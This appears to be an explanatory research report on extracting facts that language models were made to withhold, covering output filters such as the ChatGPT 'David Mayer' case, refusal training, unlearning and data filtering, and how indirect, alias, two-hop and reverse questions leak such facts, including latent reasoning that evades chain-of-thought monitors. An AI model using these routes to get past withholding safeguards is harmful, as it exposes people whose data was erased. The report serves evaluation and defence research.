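# Getting withheld facts out of language models with descriptions, roles and multi-hop questions

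## What does it mean to withhold facts about a named entity, and what is an indirect question?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict how text continues. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and they come to encode facts about people, places, works and organisations. Developers sometimes want a model to withhold some of those facts. They may have to erase a private person's information, or may have settled with someone the model defamed. Their methods range from filtering the chat to leaving the facts out of the training text. The usual test is to ask about the person by name and see whether the model reveals the fact. But people can also be identified by nickname, job or family tie, and a model that declines a question containing the name may still answer one that identifies the same person in another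 way.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that are supposed to have lost certain facts, includes a fictitious civil engineer called Jordan Avery, who works at Meridian Infrastructure and was born on 14 July 1983. If a developer wants a model not to reveal that date, Avery is the target entity and the date is the withheld fact. We also invent some details to use in questions: Avery heads Meridian's bridge division, designed the Port Ellery footbridge, writes a newspaper column as "Old Girder" and is married to the baker Lena Marsh.

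| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | What is Jordan Avery's date of birth? |
| Alias | What is Old Girder's date of birth? |
| Role | What is the date of birth of the head of bridges at Meridian Infrastructure? |
| Description | What is the date of birth of the civil engineer who designed the Port Ellery footbridge? |
| Two-hop | What is the date of birth of Lena Marsh's spouse? |
| Reverse | Which civil engineer at Meridian Infrastructure has the date of birth 14 July 1983? |

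Only the direct question contains Avery's usual name, and all the others are indirect questions. An alias is still a fixed string of letters, so a developer who thinks of it can add it to a list. Descriptions are open-ended, so no list can hold them all. But a description has to single out one person, which is harder than it looks. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) built a benchmark of questions with the names removed. They started from Wikipedia sentences and checked by hand that each description fitted only one entity. They kept 2.1% of a sample of 2,697 sentences about ten entities.

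A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires joining two or more facts, and the simplest kind is the two-hop question. Here the two facts are that Marsh's spouse is Avery and that Avery was born on 14 July 1983. Avery, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that links them. A model can write out the middle step before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought, or join the facts inside the network without writing it out, which is latent reasoning. A role question is also a multi-hop question, because it joins who holds the post with when that person was born. Some multi-hop questions do name the entity. For example, a question might ask for Avery's star sign, and a model that answers Cancer has used the withheld date.

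A reverse question gives a description and asks for the name. If the developer wants to hide the link between the person and the date, the reply "Jordan Avery" reveals it as much as the date would. Existing tests already include reverse questions. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows an example from RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, in which the user praises *The Green Mile* and asks who wrote the novel it is based on. The model is supposed to withhold the answer, Stephen King.

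That example also shows how loosely people specify what a model should withhold. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that "forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or talk about the film versions. A request to withhold a single fact can be unclear too. If a model must not reveal that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital, because that decision determines which replies count as leaks.

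### Why developers withhold facts

Much of the demand for making models withhold facts comes from the law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data as well as the data itself, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate.

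Defamation is a different problem because the "fact" is false. In 2023 the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) recounts that Hood had actually exposed the misconduct. Copyright holders object instead to models that reproduce passages from books such as the Harry Potter novels.

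Dangerous knowledge usually covers a whole subject rather than a single named entity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measures it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The goal is for a model to fail these questions while still doing well on ordinary ones.

Governments may also want silence about a leader or an event, though the evidence for this is less direct. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models were more likely to support permissive governments and more likely to say that people should not protest against restrictive ones. The Board warns that models' replies give only clues about their training, so this pattern cannot establish that anyone set out to censor.

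### Output filters, and the names that stopped ChatGPT

The easiest way to withhold a fact is to use an output filter, a separate piece of software that checks what goes in and out of the model and blocks a question or an answer. The filter does not change the model's weights, so everything the model learned about the target entity is still there.

In the best-known case, users noticed at the end of November 2024 that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name David Mayer came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same behaviour for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Users compiled a list that also included Hood, along with the CNBC news anchor David Faber and the Italian data-protection lawyer Guido Scorza. In each case the chat ended with an error message, typically "I'm unable to produce a response".

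OpenAI spokesman Metin Parlak declined to discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT may sometimes leave out information about people "to protect their privacy", according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that OpenAI did comment on David Mayer, telling reporters that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it had fixed the glitch. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that ChatGPT could say that name again by the Tuesday but still failed on the others.

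"One of our tools" suggests something outside the model, and ChatGPT's behaviour fits that. According to the Journal, when asked who David Mayer is, ChatGPT would start to answer, then stop partway and delete what it had written. A model that had learned to refuse would more likely have declined from the start. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or its test site for developers, which points to the consumer product rather than the underlying models. A name triggered the error even in the middle of an unrelated conversation. 404 Media adds that the error also appeared when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. That prompt didn't contain the forbidden string, so the filter probably also checked the model's output.

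Ars Technica traces the practice to Hood's complaint, which OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and infers that the other names were banned because of similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls that speculation. The inference is good for Turley, because ChatGPT had invented a harassment scandal about him, and plausible for Scorza, who had written publicly about using the GDPR to delete ChatGPT's data. It is weak for Zittrain, who had made no such request, and nobody has offered more than a guess about Faber.

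The episode shows that a name is a poor way to identify a person. Many people are called David Mayer, and the filter stopped ChatGPT for all of them, including any pupil of that name on a teacher's class list. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had payments frozen and travel disrupted in his last years because a Chechen militant on a watch list had used the name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether there was a connection. Online commentators had decided that OpenAI was protecting David Mayer de Rothschild, but ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", so the filter did not match that variant of the name. These answers don't show that anyone got round a block, because nothing ties Rothschild to the list and none of these outlets reports asking about a blocked person by description. Some filter designs go beyond matching strings and try to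 work out who is meant.

### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model on questions about Avery paired with replies such as "I don't know", or trains it to prefer a refusal over the true answer. Yoon and colleagues class this as changing when a model abstains while leaving its knowledge in place. How widely the model refuses depends on how it generalises from the examples. If every example contains the words "Jordan Avery", nothing in the training specifically teaches it to decline a question about Old Girder. It is also hard to tell from a refusal whether the fact is still in the weights.

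### Unlearning

Unlearning goes further and tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data. From the training data $D$, the developer picks a forget set $F$, the examples the model should lose. The rest, $R = D \setminus F$, is the retain set. In the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, unlearning succeeds when nobody can tell the altered model from one trained from scratch on $R$ alone, up to a stated tolerance. Training from scratch on $R$ would satisfy this definition, but for a large model it takes far too much compute to repeat for every erasure request.

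Most cheaper methods build on gradient ascent. Ordinary training nudges the weights so that the correct continuation becomes more probable. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that answer. If $x$ asks for Avery's date of birth and the model gives the right date a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1. Push the probability down to 0.01 and it is −4.6; at one in a million it is −13.8. The loss has no floor, so there is always more to gain by pushing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the push does not weaken even after the model has stopped predicting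 the answer, and they blame this for what happens to real models under gradient ascent, which soon lose their general abilities and produce gibberish. Developers therefore usually add a second term that rewards the model for still predicting the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, is a form of gradient ascent in which the push on each example fades as the model's probability for the answer falls below the original model's. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the model's internal activations for forget-set text towards one random direction. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lowers the model's confidence in each next token and so leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. In an example from *Forget What Comes Next*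 (2026), a model should forget that somebody's father was a florist and the mother a game developer, and RMU steers the activations for every token of the passage towards the same point, whether or not the token carries either fact.

Researchers dispute what unlearning leaves in the weights. Yoon and colleagues collect results in which a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, brought back supposedly forgotten material. For indirect questions, the problem starts with the forget set. To build *TOFU*, one of the standard benchmarks, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and instructed it to put the author's full name in every question. A method that trains on these pairs therefore has examples of direct questions only. Maini and colleagues raise the possibility that unlearning changes a model's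 outputs only around particular phrasings, and Maharjan and Liu report that unlearned models still leak facts when the question omits the name.

### Removal from the training data

A developer can remove the facts from the training text before training, so the weights contain nothing to suppress. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a working pipeline that does this for material related to biological threats. The pipeline checks every document against a keyword blocklist and sends any with two or more hits to a classifier, a small model that predicts whether the document belongs to the unwanted topic. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas filtering the data holds up better.

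Removing facts from the training data has limits too. A blocklist built on Avery's name would miss an article that refers to Avery only as the designer of the Port Ellery footbridge, so indirect references are a problem in the training text as well as in questions. Models also generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model that could still produce something that looks like Spider-Man after its developer deleted every copyrighted picture of him from the training data. Similarly, a language model might deduce a withheld fact from other facts left in its training data.

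### The leak rate and what to compare it with

The leak rate is the share of test questions on which a model reveals the withheld fact. If 12 replies out of 200 contain it, the leak rate is 6%. The tester must first decide where to look for the fact. *K-Bench* places Avery's date of birth in the weights, in the prompt or in a database that the model can consult. In its worked example, the date appears once in a summary of the model's reasoning, once in the final answer and once in the record that the database returns, so a tester who read only the final answer would have caught one of the three leaks.

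Taken alone, a leak rate on indirect questions says little. Consider some made-up results for a few hundred people like Avery, with year of birth as the withheld fact:

| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before withholding | 96% | 60% |
| After withholding | 3% | 41% |
| Never trained on the facts | 2% | 8% |

The 41% for indirect questions, compared with 3% for direct ones, shows that the withholding depends heavily on the name. The top row is there because models do worse on indirect questions even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Maharjan and Liu measured this by putting the names back into their questions. For well-known technology entities, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 74% with the name and 62% without it. So a low leak rate on indirect questions may only mean that the model could not work out which entity was meant.

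The bottom row is the never-trained control, a comparable model that never saw the withheld facts, so its leaks are guesses. Some facts are easy to guess, and an indirect question can make them easier because a description has to include information about the person it identifies. If a question describes Avery as an engineer who finished university in 2005, 1983 is a natural guess for the year of birth. In the table, guessing accounts for 8 of the 41 points, and the other 33 need another explanation. If the control had also scored 41%, the indirect questions would have given no evidence of a leak.

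A model can also score too low. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model retrained without the forget set will still get some answers partly right, so one that refuses everything behaves differently from a model that never learned the facts. TOFU accounts for this by comparing the unlearned model with a control instead of simply rewarding wrong answers. Its questions are about fictitious authors, so a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone has never seen the facts to be forgotten and can serve as the control. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute the probability each model assigns to false answers relative to a paraphrase of the true one, then test statistically whether the two models give the same distribution of ratios.

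Withholding is harder to test with real people, because retraining a large model without every page that mentions someone like Stephen King is impractical. *RWKU* (2024) has 13,131 test items about 200 celebrities but, as Yoon and colleagues note, no retrained model to compare the results with. Testers can still compare with direct questions and with the model before withholding, but they need other ways to exclude guessable questions. Maharjan and Liu needed three versions of their multiple-choice questions. Pronouns in the first version revealed the person's gender, so they replaced them with "the subject". They then drew the wrong options from people within 25 years of the right one, because dates had let models match by era. In the last version they also matched the options by gender, since a phrase like "Best Actress" could rule out some of them.

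## How does a model get from a description to the facts about an entity?

An indirect question can reveal Jordan Avery's date of birth only if the model connects "Lena Marsh's spouse" to what it has learned about Avery. Researchers have studied this step with facts that nobody was trying to hide. One of their examples is the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a model should complete with "Yoko Ono".

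The models in this report are transformers, which split the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, often 32 in a small model and 80 in a large one. Every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Much of the fact lookup seems to happen in the MLPs. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state.

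Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, describe how the Imagine prompt passes through the network:

1. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon, the bridge entity. This is the first token at which the description "the performer of Imagine" is complete.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to the last token, "is".
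3. In the later layers, the model looks up Lennon's spouse, and the hidden state at "is" comes to encode Yoko Ono.

Lennon's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Evidence for each hop

A model could also have memorised the whole answer, so researchers need evidence that it takes both steps. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested each step separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using 45,595 prompts and three sizes of the open model LLaMA-2.

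To test the first hop, they compared the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompt about "Thriller". Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition". They converted the hidden state at the end of the description into next-token probabilities and checked the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". If the model works out who the singer is, that probability should be higher for "Superstition". At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases for the model with 7 billion weights and in 78% for the one with 70 billion, compared with 50% by chance.

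To test the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that made Stevie Wonder's name more probable and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest. So larger models were better at working out whom a description meant, but no better at using that person's identity in the second hop.

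Results vary widely around these averages, depending on the kind of fact. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its anthem, the largest model passed the first test every time and the second in 82% of cases. Yang and colleagues think they may have underestimated the effect, because they looked at one layer at a time and the model may have other routes to the answer. The flat result for the second hop may not hold for newer models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning when the prompt included filler text.

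### Why the second hop can come too late

Biran and colleagues studied where in the network each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts and removed those that a model could answer using a shortcut. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may simply associate the song with her.

A tool called Patchscopes reads a hidden state by copying it into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" followed by a placeholder. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the copied state encodes. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at around layer 9 and the answer at around layer 16, averaged over prompts that the model answered correctly. Across six models, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity from the end of the description in only 46% to 75% of correct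 cases.

This order creates a problem because each layer has its own weights, so late layers may lack a fact that early layers could have retrieved. If the model identifies John Lennon only halfway through, it may already be past the layers that could have supplied his spouse. Biran and colleagues examined failures in which the model could complete both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", but not the combined prompt. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in these failures than in the successes, by as much as three layers in LLaMA 3 8B. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so lateness cannot fully explain the failures.

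A second experiment, back-patching, gives stronger support. Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue from there. This let the model use its early layers again and repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But they counted a failure as repaired if any combination of source and destination layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some repairs may be due to chance.

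A model can therefore fail an indirect question even when its weights contain both facts. It may still give the answer if it writes down the middle step first, because the second lookup can then start from the name at the first layer.

The hops also appear out of order in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. They found the expected order with two hops, but with four hops in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared on average at around layer 4 and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6. They suggest that the wording of the whole question can cue a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain. If so, a model could sometimes produce a withheld fact without first identifying the target entity.

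### Swapping the middle step

If a model goes through a middle step, replacing that step should change the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their method breaks the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. It then traces which features activate which others.

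Researchers gave a model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that ran alongside the two-step route.

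The same work suggests what determines whether a model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it has no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features that seem to be on by default whenever a user asks something. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities switch them off. When the researchers artificially activated these known-entity features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

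The switch appears to respond to whether the entity is familiar rather than whether the model has the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised the name and credited him with a famous paper that he did not write. A developer who wants to withhold only Avery's date of birth would need something more precise than this switch.

These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they needed strong interventions to get interesting effects. The examples of known entities also use names, so they don't show whether a description would act on the same mechanism.

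### Does withholding attach to the name or to the entity?

Suppose a developer has trained a model to withhold Avery's date of birth, and the model now declines to answer when asked for it directly. The training could have taught it two different things.

Under the name hypothesis, the model has learned to react to the tokens "Jordan Avery". The question about Lena Marsh's spouse doesn't contain those tokens, so the model retrieves the date as before. Under the entity hypothesis, the model has learned to react to its internal representation of Avery, the pattern in the hidden states that stands for this person. Both the name and the description produce that pattern, so both should trigger the withholding.

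| Question | Name hypothesis | Entity hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Withheld | Withheld |
| Alias, role or description | Leaks if the model can work out who is meant | Withheld |
| Two-hop, with the middle step written out | May be withheld once the model has written the name | Withheld |
| Two-hop, answered by a shortcut that bypasses Avery | Leaks | Leaks |

For the made-up results in the previous section, the name hypothesis predicts that the leak rate on indirect questions would stay near 60%, its level before withholding. The entity hypothesis predicts that it would fall to near 8%, the rate for the never-trained control. The 41% in the table would suggest that withholding carried over only partly from the name to the person.

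No published experiment seems to test the two hypotheses directly against each other, though several studies come close. A good test would be to train a model to withhold facts, ask for them indirectly, and check whether the model forms a representation of the target entity when it leaks them.

The closest research is about changing facts rather than withholding them. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited to answer "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain. The edited model still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country Pablo Picasso was a citizen of.

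They tested this with GPT-J, an older open model, on two-hop questions. When the question named the subject of the edited fact, the model used the new fact 64.3% of the time. When the question only implied the subject, it did so only 2.9% of the time. Before editing, the model had answered 51% of the first kind and 42% of the second kind correctly, so the second kind was only a little harder.

Their explanation combines the two hypotheses. The model formed a representation of the implied subject, which peaked at layers 15 to 17, and weakening it made the right answer less probable. But the model then retrieved the fact from deeper layers than it uses for a named subject, and the edit had changed only the shallow ones. A second edit brought a large improvement only if it targeted the deeper layers and used two-hop prompts. So a model can identify the right entity from a description and still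 retrieve an unaltered copy of the fact. However, this editing method is designed to change shallow layers, so unlearning methods that adjust weights throughout the network may not leave the same gap.

Some studies of unlearning also suggest that the wording of a question matters. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed tokens from questions one at a time to find the key tokens, those the answer depended on (*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*). On questions about BBC news articles, unlearned models still relied on the original key tokens in 70% of cases where they had kept the fact and 35% of cases where they had lost it. Telling the model to focus on those tokens brought back about half of the lost news answers on average. This fits the name hypothesis only loosely, because the key tokens included words such as "What" and "rise". The gap between 70% and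 35% may also arise partly because a wrong answer naturally depends on different words from a right one.

Withholding may even affect the opening of the answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned a fictitious author's name and was tested with a question identifying the author by place and date of birth. When the researchers supplied the start of the reply, up to the name, unlearned models filled in the right name about 90% of the time, so the unlearning had mostly suppressed the words leading up to the name.

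The best evidence that a developer can target the entity comes from Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They recorded a model's internal activity on prompts about a celebrity, subtracted the average activity on other prompts, and treated the difference as that person's signature. They then trained the model to behave as if the signature were damped. In Llama 3.1 8B, this training cut the rate at which questions recovered the person from 88.9% to 22.5% when they used only an alias, and from 69.7% to 21.3% when they used a description.

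Mahmood and colleagues built the signatures from prompts that contained the names, but the effect extended to questions without names, as one would expect if names and descriptions lead to a shared representation. However, the training also penalised the name's tokens directly, and leaks increased when the researchers left out this penalty. The method sometimes suppressed other musicians too. Direct questions still recovered the person less often than aliases did, at 12.9%.

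On balance, the usual methods seem to tie withholding to something narrower than the entity. Maharjan and Liu attribute this to how models store facts, arguing that the name is the main trigger for retrieving them. Mahmood and colleagues' results suggest that developers can do better by targeting the model's representation of the entity, though this makes the model somewhat worse on related entities.

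### The reversal curse

Some indirect questions fail even when nobody has withheld anything, because the model learned the fact in the other direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed this with invented people. They trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with the name first, and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with the description first. Each set had 30 facts, and each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

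| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the description of someone like Barrington, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one from the training set. Larger models, more data and more paraphrases did not help. The model can infer the name from the description if the sentence linking them is in the prompt. But training made the description more probable after the name without doing the same for the name after the description.

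Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. When asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it answered correctly 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. They say GPT-4 may have declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. In that case, some of its apparent failures to recall would have been withholding. But the original Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

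Later work found that the reversal curse depends on how developers train the model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model with a different training objective. GLM scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%, and a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. To reduce it, they train on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact.

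Suppose the training text says "Jordan Avery designed the Port Ellery footbridge" but never names the footbridge before Avery. The model may then fail to identify Avery when asked about the footbridge's designer, regardless of what the developer has done to withhold Avery's date of birth. This failure is probably more common for private people than for celebrities, since fewer texts mention them and those texts are less likely to use both orders. A tester can check for it by asking the original model who designed the footbridge before using that description to look for leaks.

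The reversal curse may also make facts harder for a developer to remove. If a model has learned both "Avery's date of birth is 14 July 1983" and "the engineer born on 14 July 1983 is Avery", it may store them as separate associations. Unlearning that trains only on questions that give the name and ask for the date could then leave the association from date to name in place.

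## Can models join two facts without writing out the middle step?

If a user asks when Lena Marsh's spouse was born, a model can write "Lena Marsh is married to Jordan Avery, who was born on 14 July 1983", or it can reply with just "14 July 1983". Both replies leak the date, but only the first contains Avery's name, which gives the developer a chance to block that reply.

Once the model has written "Jordan Avery", it is in much the same position as if the user had asked the direct question. If refusal training has taught it to react to the name, it may now refuse to continue. A monitor (a second program or model that reads the chain of thought) can also detect the name and block the reply. When the model joins the facts without writing out the middle step, which is called latent reasoning, the name appears in neither the question nor the answer. The developer then needs a filter that recognises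 the date, or one that identifies who the question is about.

But writing out the middle step, such as a person's name, also makes a leak more likely, because it can let the model reach facts it could not reach silently. If users can read the chain of thought, the name may itself be a leak, because it tells them whom the description fits. Watching for the name is less useful to a developer if models can often answer without writing it.

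### The shortcut problem

A simple way to measure latent reasoning is to ask two-hop questions and tell the model to write only the answer. However, a model can answer correctly without joining the two facts. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model should connect Johansson to 1984, and 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention both her and the United States, so the model may just associate the two. It may also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

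To exclude these shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, started with about 100,000 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any document, under any alias, which left 7,232 questions. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the search could only approximate a check of each model's training data. But the strongest results held up when the researchers extended the search to the web with Google.

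To catch guesses, they also asked each question without its starting point, for example about "the year the person was born". If a model still gave the right answer, they left that question out of its score. They also left out replies that wrote down the middle step, and counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts. The two best of the 41 models they tested scored as follows:

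| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The bottom row mostly reflects the year questions, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. Only 166 have a country in the middle, so the high scores for countries come from a small sample. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training text more often mentions facts about a country together. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the kind of bridge entity made much less difference.

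Models scored about three times as high on average on a similar set of questions that lacked precautions against shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also checked an older test, Compositional Celebrities, and found that for 85% of its questions, the starting point and the answer appeared together in one public collection of training text.

Leaks through shortcuts still matter to a developer who wants to withhold a fact, but shortcuts depend on training text that puts the description and the fact together. They may work for a famous person's best-known role and fail for a description that nobody has used before. The bridge entities in the 2024 results were countries, years, cities and universities, so those results don't cover a person like Avery.

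### Joining invented facts

Using invented facts rules out shortcuts more thoroughly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" followed by "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these chains.

For 450 of the chains, the training also included two-hop questions and answers, some with written reasoning and some without, to teach the models how to join facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked the models two-hop questions about those 243 chains, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

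All four models recalled the single facts perfectly, and they answered the two-hop questions with high accuracy when they reasoned step by step. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. The researchers also found no sign of partial success. In the two open models, where they could measure probabilities, the right city was about as probable as one picked at random from the other answers.

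One explanation from the previous section is that the model identifies the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. If facts were stored in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so the model should still answer many questions correctly if lateness were the only problem. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by storing the first facts in Llama's early layers and the second facts in later ones. The model still failed, even when they also rewarded it for representing the bridge entity partway through the network.

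Llama did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or when the researchers put them in the prompt. It also sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, the researchers taught it that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator without naming Scala. During its original training, the model had already learned who created Scala.

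Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out the middle step. It could hardly use a real fact it did not know, so the highest score it could be expected to get was about 65%, and it reached nearly a third of that. Llama was the only model tested this way, but the result shows that a language model can join two facts it learned separately.

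### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that models could join a real fact with an invented one but could not join two invented facts. They suspected that training on single facts teaches a model to produce an answer such as "Hay" in a form it cannot use to look up another fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a more detailed explanation. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts linking meaningless symbols. For 95% of these facts, the training data also included two-hop questions that used them. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. The researchers then tested it on new combinations:

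| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Succeeds | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Used in two-hop training | Partly succeeds | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only alone | Fails | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Fails | 84% |

The ordinary transformer succeeded only when the second fact had already served as the second half of a two-hop question in training. When a model gets a direct question, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify the bridge entity, so the upper layers must look up the second fact, which direct questions don't train them to do.

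Zhang and colleagues support this account with two experiments. In the first, a simple linear formula could predict the model's final hidden state from the one at layer 5 for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers contributed little. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. In the second, the researchers trained the upper layers directly on the 5% of facts, using hidden states instead of words as input. The model could then answer many of the questions it had failed.

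A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers twice (results in the last column). The second lookup can then use the layers that would have answered a direct question. This resembles the back-patching experiment from the previous section, except that the second pass is built into the model. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, looped models scored between 62% and 79% on questions whose second fact they had seen only on its own.

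The explanation also fits the Scala result. The invented fact about Hassan-Virtanen came first in the chain, and the real fact about Scala came second. A broad training set probably mentions Scala in many contexts where the model had to use facts about the language without being asked for them directly.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that training models to join facts about some people did not help them join facts about others. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. Models trained only on the biographies recalled about 97% of single facts but got almost no two-hop questions right. The researchers then added text that joined facts about some of the people, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. This raised the two-hop score for those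 people to as much as 76% on questions left out of the training text, but the score for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%.

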